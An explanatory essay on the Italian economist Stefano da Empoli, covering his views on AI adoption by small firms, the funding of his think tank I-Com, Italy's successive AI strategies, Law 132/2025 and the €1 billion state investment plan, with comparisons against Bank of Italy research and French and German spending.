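# Stefano da Empoli on Italy's AI strategies, AI authorities and AI law

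## Who da Empoli is and which Italian measures he has judged

Stefano da Empoli is an Italian economist who has worked on public policy for artificial intelligence (AI) since 2018. He founded and runs the Istituto per la Competitività (I-Com), a think tank with offices in Rome and Brussels, and he teaches economics at Roma Tre University. Since 2018, Italy has produced a set of expert proposals for a national AI strategy, two strategies and, in September 2025, a law. Da Empoli helped write the proposals as a member of a group that the economic development ministry appointed. He has judged the two strategies, which other people wrote.

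### Career and books

Da Empoli came to AI fairly late. According to I-Com's *About us*, he took a master's degree in economics at Coripe, a postgraduate consortium in Piedmont, and another at George Mason University in Virginia, and he has published mainly on energy markets, infrastructure services and the running of institutions. He writes for Italian newspapers, including *Il Foglio* and *Il Sole 24 Ore*, and has done studies and consultancy for the Senate, the OECD, the culture ministry and companies. In July 2020 he told two Senate committees that he would speak mostly about economics, his main field, and less about the technology, according to the transcript in the Senato della Repubblica's *Indagine conoscitiva sull'intelligenza artificiale* (2020).

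His three books on AI all came out first in Italian:

- *Intelligenza artificiale: ultima chiamata* ("last call"), from Bocconi's university press, October 2019. He built it, as he told the Senate, on the difference between those who develop AI and those who adopt it. He presented it in Rome, Milan and Turin and then in Brussels, where, by the account in I-Com's *Intelligenza artificiale*, he discussed it with Irene Tinagli, who chaired the European Parliament's economic affairs committee, and Roberto Viola, the head of the European Commission's digital department.
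- *L'economia di ChatGPT*, with the subtitle "between false fears and real risks", from the publisher Egea, 2023. Bocconi University's *AI?* describes it as an attempt to measure benefits and risks calmly, between people who dread AI and people who exalt it. I-Com organised a Brussels presentation in January 2024 with Brando Benifei, one of the two members of the European Parliament who steered the EU's AI regulation through it, and Lucilla Sioli, then the Commission's director for AI.
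- *Intelligenza artificiale e competitività*, also from Egea, 2025. His co-author is Luca Gatto, a senior manager at Sace, the state-owned export credit company, and a lecturer at Luiss Business School. It is a practical guide that takes entrepreneurs and managers through the introduction of AI in eight steps. Rusconi, in *Artificial Intelligence in Italian SMEs, the challenge of skills and governance*, interviewed both authors about it for *Il Sole 24 Ore*.

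Da Empoli discusses European rules with some of the people in Brussels who make them, largely at events held by his own institute.

### I-Com and its funding

Da Empoli set up I-Com in 2005 with scholars, professionals and managers. It publishes studies, holds conferences, runs training and does consultancy work on digital policy, energy, innovation, health and institutions. In 2017 it joined the Global Trade and Innovation Policy Alliance, a network of think tanks that favours open trade and an active role for governments in innovation. I-Com's *Mission* promises "absolute independence from political parties" but does not promise independence from companies. It also allows for work done on the institute's own initiative "or upon request from partners".

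The Anna Lindh Foundation, a Euro-Mediterranean foundation whose Italian network includes I-Com, puts the institute's annual budget at €1.4 million in its online profile *Istituto per la Competitività*. The money comes from private memberships, sponsorships and consultancies, but the profile gives no breakdown. It is undated but mentions events of 2017, so the figure may well have changed since. According to the profile, every supporting member has a seat in I-Com's assembly alongside the founders, and the assembly approves the annual budget and the plan of activities that the board proposes. Companies that pay as supporting members therefore have a formal say in what the institute works on, though this does not amount to a say in what it concludes.

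Tobacco Tactics' *Institute for Competitiveness (I-Com)*, a page by researchers who monitor the tobacco industry, lists the partners shown on I-Com's website on 14 October 2020. They included Amazon, Google, Huawei, Qualcomm, the energy company Enel, the drug makers Johnson & Johnson and MSD, and the EU office of British American Tobacco. The list is now six years old. I-Com has also used "partner", "supporting member" and "corporate member" in different places, so it is not certain that each of these firms sat in the assembly.

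The list is still relevant to judging his views. Amazon and Google sell cloud computing, the rented computing power on which most firms run their AI. Twelve weeks before the date of that snapshot, da Empoli had told the Senate that European cloud projects must not leave small firms with more expensive or worse services than non-European suppliers already offered. Someone with no sponsors could hold that view, and his reason for it, the effect on small firms, can be judged on its merits. But companies among I-Com's partners stood to gain if the Senate agreed with him. Tobacco Tactics documented a similar overlap in another field. In 2020 I-Com urged the EU to include "harm reduction" in its cancer plan, meaning a shift of smokers towards products such as e-cigarettes. British American Tobacco was on I-Com's partner list that autumn but was no longer there by 3 November.

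The clearest case on AI is the "policy breakfast" that I-Com held on 2 July 2025 "in collaboration with Microsoft", on AI, investment and sustainability, with Italy as the example. After opening remarks by Jeremy Rollison, head of policy at Microsoft, da Empoli presented a study that I-Com had produced for the session. As summarised in I-Com's *Policy Breakfast on The impact of AI on EU competitiveness*, the study rated Italy's cloud computing as highly satisfactory in take-up and market value, and counted 14 supercomputers in the country. But it found that 8.2% of Italian firms used at least one AI technology, against an EU average of 13.48%, which put Italy fourth from last among the 27 member states.

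Microsoft sells cloud services and AI tools to exactly these firms, so a finding that they use too little AI suits it. I-Com did not state in its account whether Microsoft had paid for the study. But the two percentages match Eurostat's figures for 2024, so the gap does not depend on who paid for the event. The discussion also departed from the line one might expect at a technology company's event. Malgorzata Nikowska, the Commission official who gave the keynote, wanted existing rules fully implemented before any talk of simplifying them. The participants agreed that many small European firms were committed to complying with the EU's AI regulation and saw it as a way to compete with large companies on equal terms.

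This calls for some care with da Empoli's views on regulation and cloud services, where I-Com's partners have the most direct interests. It matters much less for, say, his opinion of how a ministry should organise training.

### From expert proposals to a law

In late 2018 the economic development ministry (MISE) appointed a group of thirty experts on AI and a parallel group on blockchain. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, each group had ten members from business, ten from research centres, universities, think tanks and public administrations, and ten from labour, the professions, consumer groups and the rest of civil society. The AI group met six times between January and May 2019, and split into smaller groups on ethics and law, research, the data economy, skills and public administration.

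Several drafts followed. The fifth, MISE's *Proposte per una Strategia Italiana per l'Intelligenza Artificiale* (2019), is dated 10 May and has 83 pages. The July version, MISE's *Proposte per una strategia italiana per l'intelligenza artificiale* (2019), has 106. It is a set of recommendations from independent experts, and its introduction states that it does not bind the government. Da Empoli is on the membership list at the end, but the list doesn't match names to chapters, so it is unclear which passages he wrote. The ministry also wrote its own draft strategy for public consultation, in which it called the experts' text the "conceptual horizon" of the national strategy.

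The final version of the expert proposals appeared on 2 July 2020. Three weeks later, da Empoli spoke about it by video link to the Senate's committees on public works and on industry. He called it "our document", admitted that Italy had taken up the subject a little later than other countries, and said he hoped the proposals would be put into practice fairly quickly. A shorter text, the *Strategia Nazionale per l'Intelligenza Artificiale* (2020), followed in September 2020, with chapters on firms, public administration, citizens, skills and data. The government's full programme followed fourteen months later.

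That programme, the Governo Italiano's *Programma strategico Intelligenza Artificiale 2022-2024* (2021), is dated 24 November 2021. The ministries for research and for economic development produced it with the minister for technological innovation. It sets out 24 policies for the ministries to carry out over three years. The ministries thanked nine people by name for the drafting. Da Empoli is not one of them, but three of the nine, Barbara Caputo, Rita Cucchiara and Michela Milano, had sat with him in the group of thirty.

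A new government turned to a new committee for the 2024-2026 strategy, and da Empoli was not a member. The government asked the committee's fourteen members to advise it on a national law and on AI policy, and published their text as the national strategy. AgID's *Pubblicato il documento completo della Strategia Italiana per l'Intelligenza Artificiale 2024-2026* (2024), which announced the full text on 22 July 2024, lists all the members. Gianluigi Greco, a professor of computer science at the University of Calabria, coordinated the committee. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who writes on the ethics of technology, and Cucchiara, a computer scientist, had also been in the 2018 group. Cucchiara is the only person on all three lists.

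Colleagues of da Empoli helped write each strategy, but he is not listed as a contributor to either. This gives him some distance from them, but it does not make him a neutral judge, because one obvious standard for measuring them is the earlier text he helped write.

Unlike the earlier measures, Law 132/2025 is binding. It began as a government bill, and a Senate committee was starting hearings on it when the 2024-2026 strategy came out. Parliament amended and passed the bill, and the law, dated 23 September 2025, took effect on 10 October. There is no known statement by da Empoli about any role in drafting it.

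### The AI Act, AgID and ACN

The Italian law works alongside the EU's AI Act (regulation 2024/1689), which applies in every member state without needing a national law. The Act sets duties by level of risk. It bans a few practices, such as scoring citizens by their social behaviour. High-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must meet requirements on data quality, documentation and human oversight. For chatbots and similar systems, the main duty is to tell people that they are dealing with a machine. Most other uses face few new obligations. The European Commission itself supervises the makers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT.

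Much of the remaining supervision falls to the member states. Each must name at least one *market surveillance authority*, which checks AI systems that are on sale or in use and can order a company to correct or withdraw them. Each must also name at least one *notifying authority*, which approves and monitors the organisations that assess certain high-risk systems before they reach the market. One authority must be the country's single point of contact. Member states also set penalties within the Act's limits and provide at least one "regulatory sandbox", a supervised setting in which firms can try out a system before they sell it. The national authorities must work independently and without bias, but a state may give the job to an existing body or create a new one.

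Italy chose two existing agencies as its AI authorities. AgID, the Agency for Digital Italy, dates from 2012 and guides public administration's move to digital services, mainly through technical rules and a national plan. Its staff contributed to the 2019 expert proposals on AI policy, and it housed the technical secretariat that helped draft the 2024-2026 AI strategy. ACN, the National Cybersecurity Agency, dates from 2021 and protects the country's networks and public systems against attack. Law 132/2025 makes AgID the notifying authority and ACN the market surveillance authority and point of contact. Both agencies answer to the prime minister's office, and the government chooses their directors. Parliament, by contrast, elects the board of Italy's data protection authority.

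## Why he puts the use of AI by ordinary firms first

Da Empoli wants Italian AI policy to reach ordinary firms that will buy AI but never build it. He made this case most fully to the two Senate committees on 23 July 2020, and he returns to it in all three of his books.

### Two tasks, two policies

Da Empoli bases his argument on the difference between developing AI, which includes both research and building systems, and adopting it. He compared AI to electricity, which every sector ends up using. He told the senators that even if Italy's small elite of developers grew, it would remain a very small share of the country's firms, while adoption would in theory concern all of them, down to the very smallest. He placed Italy, for now, "more on the demand side", according to the transcript published by the Senato della Repubblica.

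His claim about developers has held up. The University of Padua and Infocamere, the data company of the chambers of commerce, counted almost 15,000 Italian firms focused on AI in 2025, according to Radiocor's *AI: UniPadova/Infocamere, in Italia quasi 15mila imprese in 2025* (2026). About 93% of them were micro-enterprises. Italy has more than four million firms, so developers make up well under 1% of them.

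Da Empoli concluded that developing AI and adopting it need quite different policies. Development requires scale, and he thought Italy would make no progress without European alliances on projects large enough to matter. Policies for adoption have to reach even the smallest firms, which are likely to find the change hardest. He did not ask Italy to give up on development, but he complained that policy for AI "excellence" tended not to address adoption explicitly.

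Da Empoli thought Italy could not act alone because of the investment figures he showed the senators, which came from Stanford University's annual report on AI and are now out of date. In 2018 private companies invested an estimated $18.7 billion in AI in the United States and $14.35 billion in China. They invested $1.255 billion in Europe's five largest countries combined, including Italy, and most of that was British. He therefore wanted a partnership with the United Kingdom even after Brexit. Of 41 AI start-ups worth more than $1 billion in 2019, he counted 18 American, 17 Chinese and one European. He was more hopeful about research, where he thought Europe led in publications and top scientists, though it risked losing the scientists to America and Asia.

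### What the readiness index measured

He had better news on adoption. Italy ranked 13th of the 28 countries then in the EU on I-Com's index of "AI readiness". It had just slipped from 24th to 25th on the Digital Economy and Society Index, the European Commission's general index of digital progress.

The two rankings differ partly because I-Com's index gave more weight to technologies that firms had already bought. Da Empoli said that neither Istat, Italy's statistics office, nor Eurostat, the EU's, had a precise indicator for AI at the time. I-Com instead used Eurostat data on related technologies and other factors, so the index estimated a country's potential to adopt AI, not how many firms used it. He also acknowledged that the overall score hid large differences, and compared it to the chicken of Trilussa, a Roman poet who joked that if one man eats two chickens and another eats none,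 they have eaten one each on average. Italy did well on some technologies, such as manufacturing robots, which he said did not necessarily use AI, but very badly on skills.

The index turned out to rate Italy too highly. Eurostat now measures AI use directly, and Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, usage among enterprises doubles* puts Italy 18th in the EU for 2025. One likely reason is that the index uses averages, so plenty of robots can make up for a shortage of trained people, which they probably can't do in a firm.

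### His remedies and his reasons

Da Empoli wanted research to be concentrated, and he backed the single national AI institute in the expert proposals, as he had in his 2019 book.

Da Empoli wanted training for firms to be spread across the country. The Commission's white paper of February 2020 foresaw one digital innovation hub specialised in AI in each member state, which would give firms training, advice and testing. He thought this too timid for a large country full of small firms, and proposed a main hub with local branches, housed in existing organisations to keep the network light. Senator Tiraboschi of Forza Italia asked why Italy needed branches when Germany had one AI centre and France two or three. Da Empoli answered that research gains from being in one place, but that small firms can make less use of a hub's services the further away it is. He thought training should start with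 managers, and that advice mattered almost as much. When Tiraboschi asked about hotels, he said that training and advice had to reach each one, but that more sophisticated AI services made sense only for an association or network of hotels.

Italy did get an institute, AI4I in Turin, but its work does not follow this division of labour. In AI4I (2026), its president, Fabio Pammolli, describes a platform called SUK that analyses what a company needs, helps it understand its data and matches it with AI products and suppliers. He also wants small and medium-sized firms to have access to computing power. This adoption work is close to what da Empoli had in mind for the hubs.

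Da Empoli argued that Italy needed to produce more specialists, for instance through doctorates, and to include some AI teaching in every degree course. Lawyers, doctors and journalists would work with these systems and would need to know how to question them and interpret their answers. He saw rigid university curricula as a bigger obstacle than cost. When Tiraboschi asked what the retraining would cost the country, da Empoli said his side had made no estimate.

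He also wanted AI measures to follow the example of Industry 4.0, the Italian programme of tax incentives for firms that buy digital machinery and software. He argued that since the Second World War Italian firms have innovated mainly by buying machines, and more recently software, so a policy that makes buying easier suits how they already work.

He wanted technology to be easy to buy, so he also made it a condition of European cloud projects that small firms should not pay more or get less. He applied the same argument to regulation, warning that heavy rules would discourage small firms most.

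### From buying technology to preparing for it

Da Empoli has always treated skills as the main obstacle, but over the years he has put more weight on how firms are run. In December 2019, in an interview for Adecco Group's *The industrial challenge to artificial intelligence*, he listed five Italian advantages:

- flexible organisation;
- customised products;
- strength in selling to other businesses;
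- a habit of mixing competition with cooperation;
- access to technology at very low cost, which he called the most decisive.

By 2023 he was arguing that generative AI would spread faster than electricity or computers had, because it needs little new infrastructure, and that the hard part was rethinking how people work. He thought this favoured Italy's small family firms, which have little capital but few decision-makers, and whose owners tend to think long term. His interviewer for Bocconi University objected that many of those owners are ageing and that most small firms have weak management. Da Empoli agreed and pointed to the proposal that closes his book, which is that the state should pay for help with investment and training, but first for an assessment of how technologically prepared a firm is and how far it lags behind others in its industry. He expected this assessment to improve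 the results of programmes that were then funded mainly by EU recovery money.

The 2025 guide applies this argument to the individual firm. He and Gatto told Rusconi that the most common mistake is to treat technology as the crucial issue, when organisation and training matter much more. They advise the head of the firm to take charge, start with a few testable projects, measure the results and extend only what works. They think training lags partly because AI looks easy to use, so companies spend on the tool and not on the people who will use it. They see business associations and industrial districts as a way for small entrepreneurs with no technical background to learn from other firms, including from their mistakes.

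Da Empoli's view that organisation matters more than technology is slightly at odds with his praise for Industry 4.0, since it implies that an incentive to buy technology addresses only the easier part of the problem. The 2023 proposal partly fixes this by putting an assessment before the purchase.

### How many firms use AI now

The AI adoption figures I-Com presented in July 2025 were out of date within months. Istat's *Imprese e ICT* (2025), published that December, reported that the share of Italian firms using AI had doubled from 8.2% to 16.4%. The EU average for 2025 was 20%, according to TIM's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026), which summarises Eurostat's data. All these figures exclude firms with fewer than ten workers.

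| Share of firms using AI | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, 10 to 249 workers | 7.7% | 15.7% |
| Italy, 250 workers or more | 32.5% | 53.1% |
| Italy, all with at least 10 | 8.2% | 16.4% |
| EU, all with at least 10 | 13.5% | 20.0% |

The gap in AI use between large and smaller Italian firms grew from 25 percentage points to 37 in a single year, while the gap for most other digital technologies has been shrinking. In Radiocor's *Ai: Butti, accelera adozione delle imprese* (2026), Alessio Butti, the government's undersecretary for innovation, said large Italian firms are now close to their European counterparts, at 53.1% against 55%. So most of Italy's remaining lag is among small and medium-sized firms, where da Empoli said the effort should go.

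Butti also quoted newer figures from Istat's business census, released on 29 October 2026, which found that 23.2% of firms with at least ten workers used AI, as did 16.5% of those with at least three. The earlier 16.4% figure came from a separate survey, so the rise to 23.2% may partly reflect a different method.

It is less clear how much these firms do with AI. When Istat asked them what they used it for, 33.4% named none of the listed business purposes, up from 15.5% a year earlier. Most of that group had fewer than 50 workers. A firm may count as an "adopter" even if someone there only occasionally uses a chatbot.

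In the same survey, only 11.5% of the firms without AI in 2025 had considered using it. This casts doubt on da Empoli's reading of a poll he cited to the Senate, in which only 9% of companies did not expect to use AI. He took it as a sign of growing awareness, which policy had to turn into investment. Of those that had considered AI in the survey, 58.6% named a lack of skills as an obstacle, 47.3% unclear law and 43.0% high costs. The ranking supports his emphasis on skills, but it leaves out the large majority that had not considered AI. For them, an explanation of what AI could do for their business, the first form of help he named in 2019, looks more useful than a subsidy.

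### Productivity and subsidies

The economic case for adoption depends on whether AI makes firms more productive. At the hearing, da Empoli presented an I-Com study of four related technologies: cloud services, two kinds of management software and the analysis of large data sets. Firms that used them were more likely to be in a higher revenue class than non-users of similar size, sector and region. This suggests that the technologies help, but successful firms also have more money to spend on software.

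Bank of Italy economists Bellomarini, Bertolotti and colleagues (2026) have since run a stricter test of the effects of AI itself. *L'adozione dell'intelligenza artificiale* follows about 900 Italian firms from 2022 to 2026. It compares changes over time in firms that took up AI in 2024, 2025 or 2026 with changes in similar firms that had not yet done so, and finds no systematic effect on revenue per worker, employment or investment. In the Bank's wider survey, 70% of the firms using AI reported no effect on labour productivity so far, though half expected a gain within three years.

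That makes it harder to argue that firms gain quickly from adopting AI. Rusconi cited a figure of 12% average revenue growth among adopters to da Empoli and Gatto, who did not dispute it. The Bank's economists are cautious about their own result because the period is short and reorganisation costs may come before the benefits. They also cite research that does find gains, including Ropele and Tagliabracci's *The economic impact of artificial intelligence*, which covers Italian firms with at least 50 employees and so leaves out the small firms da Empoli worries about most.

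Long-run estimates are more favourable to his argument. A common method multiplies four numbers: the share of work tasks that AI could affect, the share of those tasks where using it is profitable, the saving on each task, and the weight of labour in those activities. The economist Daron Acemoglu uses 0.199, 0.23, 0.27 and 0.57, which gives a gain of about 0.7% over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel use 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.57 and get 0.68 points a year, almost ten times as much. Policy can influence the second and third numbers, and so the size of the gain. The Bank's economists use a more detailed model of the Italian economy and estimate that AI would add 0.2 points a year to labour productivity growth if adoption is slow, and 1.1 if it is fast.

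Bellomarini and colleagues are less favourable to incentives of the Industry 4.0 kind. They argue that generic subsidies or tax credits for digital technology tend to reach many firms without changing any of them much. They prefer selective grants and vouchers for pilot projects and specialised applications, with technical centres that assess each project and then help the firm carry it out. They also cite Fabiano Schivardi and Tom Schmitz's model of the earlier wave of computers and software, in which only policies aimed directly at poor management closed southern Europe's productivity gap with Germany, while subsidies for adoption or education did not. Da Empoli's paid assessment fits this evidence better than a tax break open to any firm that buys the right equipment.

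The Bank's economists agree with his diagnosis of local support and find the result disappointing. Italy now has a wide network of hubs and similar centres, but it is fragmented and short of stable funding. The national "competence centres", which help firms with new technology, received €186 million in total between 2019 and 2025. Germany's Fraunhofer institute alone receives €2.2 billion of public money a year.

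They also identify a problem that his two-part scheme handles poorly. Small firms can use general tools, such as chatbots, but only large companies can afford custom systems. Few suppliers make products for, say, a small ceramics factory, because demand is scattered and each factory keeps its data differently. Somebody has to develop those products before small firms can adopt them, so a policy for adoption also needs a policy for developers who work much more closely with factories than with research institutes.

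### Dependence on foreign suppliers

At the 2020 hearing Senator Croatti of the Five Star Movement asked whether Italy would be "colonised" by technology it did not produce, pulled along behind the United States. Da Empoli answered his other questions, on the regions and on industrial incentives, but did not answer that one directly. He came closest when the chair asked about rivalry between member states. He said Europe had no technology giants of its own and was starting from further behind, but had strengths in industry and needed to invest "more and better". Earlier in the session he had tied technological sovereignty to investment and to rules that reflect European values. He thus treated dependence as a problem for Europe to solve, while Italian firms used the technology available to them.

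Bernabè, Zizza and colleagues (2026), in *Dal modello alla fabbrica*, think this order is risky because a firm can become more efficient in the short run but more dependent in the long run. Franco Bernabè, a former head of the energy company Eni and of Telecom Italia, now chairs TechVisory, which published the paper with the magazine Rivista.AI. He and his co-authors define sovereignty as the ability to choose, which means knowing where one's data is and being able to replace a supplier when prices, politics or technology change. They do not want Italy to build everything itself, which they regard as impossible for any European country.

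Their argument is strongest for manufacturing. An Italian manufacturer's advantage often lies in its machine settings, recipes for materials, test results and maintenance records. Each time staff put this information into an outside AI system, some of that knowledge leaves the firm's control. They cite Samsung, which in 2023 let employees in its semiconductor division use ChatGPT. In less than three weeks, without any attack on the company, staff had entered confidential source code, test patterns for finding defective chips and the transcript of an internal meeting. A supplier can also raise its prices, withdraw a model or suspend access after a customer has built its work around the service.

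The Samsung case is not enough to support the general argument, because employees put secrets into a service their company did not control, and a European chatbot on the same terms would have created much the same problem. Bernabè and colleagues recommend separate systems for sensitive data, which would solve much of this problem whatever the supplier's nationality. They also do not argue for less adoption. They accept heavy use of foreign models and think Italy should combine AI with its own industrial specialities.

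Their point about replacing suppliers is harder for da Empoli to accommodate. In 2020 he judged cloud services by price and quality, but a service can pass that test when a firm signs up and still be very expensive to leave. The Bank of Italy's economists also worry that suppliers with market power will capture part of any subsidy by raising prices. They recommend competitive public purchasing, open standards and shared infrastructure. Small firms would need such protections most, since they can rarely negotiate terms with a large cloud company.

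## His judgement of the strategies and the public money behind them

In July 2020, da Empoli complained to the Senate that Italy had come late to AI, since many other countries had already presented national strategies by the time the Italian experts began work. He thought the EU had also moved too late. He hoped the government would act quickly on the experts' proposals, but it took almost 17 months to follow them with a full programme. It has since added another strategy and a plan to invest up to €1 billion.

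Da Empoli's known remarks since then are about results and what the state should do for firms. No known assessment by him covers the text of either strategy or the size and design of the €1 billion plan.

### The expert proposals and the 2022-2024 programme

The experts wrote that AI had enormous potential but needed a direction. An 83-page draft, *Strategia italiana per l'intelligenza artificiale*, subtitled "towards the RenAIssance", includes a chapter on carrying out the strategy that covers Italy's place in Europe, a national system for governing science and technology, education, and the regulation of AI and data.

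Da Empoli was vague about money when he discussed the final version with the senators. He said that all the national strategies added together still fell far short of American and Chinese spending. He explained that his side had not costed the retraining of the workforce because training in AI was part of a much wider effort, and any figure risked being far too low or far too high. That is a fair point about method, but the senators still had no figure for the measure he cared about most. The Italian market was also tiny: he cited an estimate by the Politecnico di Milano, a technical university, that spending on AI in Italy had grown from about €80 million in 2018 to €200 million in 2019.

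The government's *Strategia Nazionale per l'Intelligenza Artificiale* of September 2020 called for a "great pact" between the public and private sectors. Neither had enough money or research capacity alone, so the idea was to pool their resources and give Italy the scale to compete internationally.

The 2022-2024 programme was more detailed. The *Programma Strategico* has six objectives and eleven priority sectors, and groups its 24 policies into three areas:

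- talent and skills;
- research;
- applications in firms and public administration.

The ministries' diagnosis was close to da Empoli's. In *Strategic Program*, the English version, they described lively research communities that often lacked scale and struggled to attract foreign talent, and an AI industry that was growing fast but still contributed less to the economy than those in similar European countries. They also made adoption an explicit aim, for companies as well as public bodies. His 2020 complaint that adoption was neglected therefore doesn't apply to this programme, at least on paper.

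The programme was weaker at setting priorities. Its eleven priority sectors, which include manufacturing, farming, banking, tourism and national security, cover nearly all of the Italian economy. The ministries expected much of the money to come from the national recovery plan, through which Italy spent its share of the EU's pandemic recovery fund. Da Empoli came closest to judging that spending in 2023, when he proposed assessing firms before paying for their technology.

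### The 2024-2026 strategy and his verdict on results

The next strategy, AgID's *Italian Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2024-2026* (2024), has separate chapters on research, public administration, firms and training, and another on monitoring. Da Empoli had pressed the Senate on firms and training.

About a year into this strategy, he said that Italy was on course to miss its 2030 targets. He was speaking at a conference at the Chamber of Deputies on 17 June 2025, where I-Com presented a study it had produced with TeamSystem, an Italian business software company. The press coverage collected in I-Com's *L'impresa dell'IA* (2025) includes two statements by him. In one, he said that Italy would fall short "at the current pace" and needed public incentives, along with training and guidance, above all for firms with fewer than 50 employees. In the other, he said that without incentives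 and state action on skills Italy would not even get close, so the system needed a "positive shock".

The target was for 60% of firms with at least ten workers to use AI by 2030. His forecast was reasonable when he made it, because the share had risen only from 5% in 2023 to 8.2% in 2024, and at 3.2 points a year it would have reached about 27% by 2030. Then it doubled to 16.4% in 2025. If it kept rising by 8.2 points a year, it would reach 57% in 2030, just short of the target. Italy has come much closer to the required pace than he expected, and without the shock he asked for. But one year of rapid growth, probably helped by cheap chatbots, is a weak basis for a five-year forecast. And since even occasional use may count, Italy could meet the target without much change in how firms work.

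The study's estimate of the benefits needs more caution. I-Com calculated that reaching 60% would bring Italian firms about €1.3 trillion in additional revenue. It also found that firms using AI in 2024 had 12% more revenue than similar firms that did not. If that 12% were the effect of AI, the new adopters would need existing revenues of almost €11 trillion, about five times Italy's GDP, to gain €1.3 trillion in a single year. The estimate therefore makes sense only as a total over several years. It also assumes that AI caused the 12% gap, but the Bank of Italy's economists found no such effect when they followed firms over time.

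The study's policy advice was more specific than da Empoli's call for a shock. I-Com wanted simpler access to Transition 5.0 (a tax credit for firms that invest in digital technology and save energy) and better digital training for people who run companies. It also wanted incentives to cover software subscriptions. This last proposal updates da Empoli's earlier case for Industry 4.0, which relied on the Italian habit of buying machines. A small firm is more likely to subscribe to an AI service than to buy one outright, so a tax break designed for purchases may not help it. TeamSystem sells such subscriptions and would benefit from the change, but that does not weaken the argument.

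I-Com also surveyed smaller companies with the small-business arm of Confindustria, the main employers' association. Among those already using AI, 67.4% named skills as the main obstacle, compared with 34.8% for resistance to change. Yet only 12.4% of the companies surveyed had organised any training. About 69% wanted tax incentives and 68% wanted government-funded training. Companies would want tax relief anyway, so their answers are not evidence that it works. The low figure for training is more useful, because it suggests that many firms know they lack skills but don't train their staff.

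### Where the €1 billion comes from

Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni announced the investment plan at a conference in Rome in March 2024. Reuters reported that the fund would start with €1 billion and that Agostino Scornajenchi, then chief executive of CDP Venture Capital, said it could raise another €3 billion from private investors. In April the company included the €1 billion in its business plan for 2024-2028. CDP Venture Capital (2024) aimed to manage €8 billion by 2028, so AI would account for an eighth of the total.

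Parliament gave the plan a legal basis in Article 23 of Law 132/2025. The article caps funding at €1 billion for AI, cybersecurity, quantum computing and telecommunications technologies such as 5G combined.

The €1 billion comes from an existing venture capital fund, which Parliament created in the budget law for 2019, according to the Senate's budget office in Senato della Repubblica's *Disposizioni e delega al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2024). The state had already transferred the fund's money to CDP Venture Capital, and the account held €1.77 billion in June 2024. The full €1 billion would take up 56% of that balance, leaving less for start-ups in other fields. The state budget's allocation to the fund was also due to fall, from €605 million for 2024 to €5 million for 2025.

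CDP Venture Capital can put the money into companies by setting up special funds that buy stakes in them, or by co-investing through its existing funds. In both cases the state acquires shares or something close to them, such as a loan that converts into shares. The state can sell its stake at a profit and reinvest if the company grows, but it loses its money if the company fails. A grant or tax credit costs the state the full amount but doesn't reduce the owners' stake.

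In October 2024 CDP Venture Capital (2024) said it would put half of the total into a dedicated AI fund and invest the other half in AI applications, together with its funds for manufacturing, life sciences, energy, space, infrastructure and food production. It is unclear how much of the money had reached companies by late 2026.

The bill also allowed investment in larger innovative firms based in Italy, to turn them into "national technology champions". It gave the prime minister's digital department and ACN seats on the funds' governing bodies, alongside the business ministry. This is awkward for ACN because, as market surveillance authority, it may have to order a company to withdraw an AI system while helping to run a fund that owns part of that company.

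Almost all of this money supports what da Empoli classes as developing AI rather than using it. A furniture maker that wants to use AI cannot apply, because the money buys stakes in AI companies. The half reserved for AI applications could still help such firms indirectly if it pays for products made for small factories.

### Italy beside France and Germany

Federico Mollicone, a member of parliament for Meloni's party, Brothers of Italy, spoke at the same conference as da Empoli in June 2025. He presented the €1 billion as the government's answer to Italy's low AI adoption, and said in an interview afterwards that it put Italy among Europe's leading investors, alongside France and Germany.

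The figures do not support him. The closest French equivalent to CDP Venture Capital is Bpifrance, the public investment bank, which announced in February 2025 that it would invest up to €10 billion in AI by 2029. That is about €146 per resident, compared with about €17 for the Italian plan, which covers almost the same years, 2024 to 2028. The French total may include more kinds of finance, but even a fifth of it would be twice the Italian maximum. Germany's federal government promised €3 billion for its AI strategy in 2018 and raised this to €5 billion in 2020, to be spent by 2025. That is about €60 per resident, though much of it was for research, so the comparison with Italy's share purchases is rougher.

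All these figures are promises, and governments often spend less than they announce. Italy also pays for AI research through its universities and has done so through the recovery plan, so its total effort is larger than €1 billion. But Mollicone was speaking about that sum. Even if private investors added the €3 billion that Scornajenchi hoped for, the Italian total would be less than half of what Bpifrance alone has promised.

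### Is the problem money, direction or execution?

The government believes Italy now has both a plan and the means to carry it out. Alessio Butti, the undersecretary for innovation, told Astorri in *Ora un campione italiano dell'intelligenza artificiale* that much of the strategy committee's work had gone into the law. He wanted the €1 billion to help create an Italian AI champion, and said the government was also considering a new guarantee fund. With a guarantee, the state promises to repay part of a loan if the borrower can't. Depending on its rules, such a fund could help ordinary firms that need to borrow for AI but don't want to sell shares.

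The centre-left Partito Democratico, in opposition, voted against the bill in June 2025, partly because it thought the bill lacked resources (*DDL sull'intelligenza artificiale*, 2025). A month later, Luca Manuelli wrote in the magazine Industria Italiana that the bill was a step forward but lacked direction as well as money (*Arriva la legge italiana per l'IA. Ma non non basta*, 2025). He warned that the law might never be applied without dedicated funds, independent authorities and someone to steer the whole effort.

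The claim that the law has no dedicated funds seems to clash with Article 23, which provides a sum for buying stakes in technology companies, but it is largely right about the rest of the law. The bill committed the state to promoting AI in production, and the Senato della Repubblica's budget office warned that this could lead to costly incentives for which the bill provided no money. Schools and adult education centres were to teach people about AI with the staff and money they already had, so the training that da Empoli calls for has to come out of existing budgets. The budget office asked the government which existing resources it meant to use.

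Manuelli proposed spending part of the defence budget on a national plan for "dual-use" AI, which has both civilian and military uses, and having state-owned companies lead in applying it. Just 1% of the defence ministry's budget, which is more than €30 billion a year, would exceed the €200 million a year that the €1 billion plan averages over five years. But defence needs would influence the choice of projects, and those needs have little in common with the needs of a hotel or a small food producer.

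Bellomarini and colleagues, economists at the Bank of Italy, put more weight on direction. They ask for one coherent strategy that guides firms through adoption and supports specialised suppliers. They also want the state to provide legal certainty, shared data and access to computing centres, which neither the firms nor the suppliers can easily secure alone.

Like the opposition and Manuelli, da Empoli asks for more public money, but he wants it to come with training and guidance for the smallest firms, which is closer to the Bank's position. His call for a shock does not specify how large the incentives should be, and the evidence on untargeted subsidies is a reason to settle their design first.

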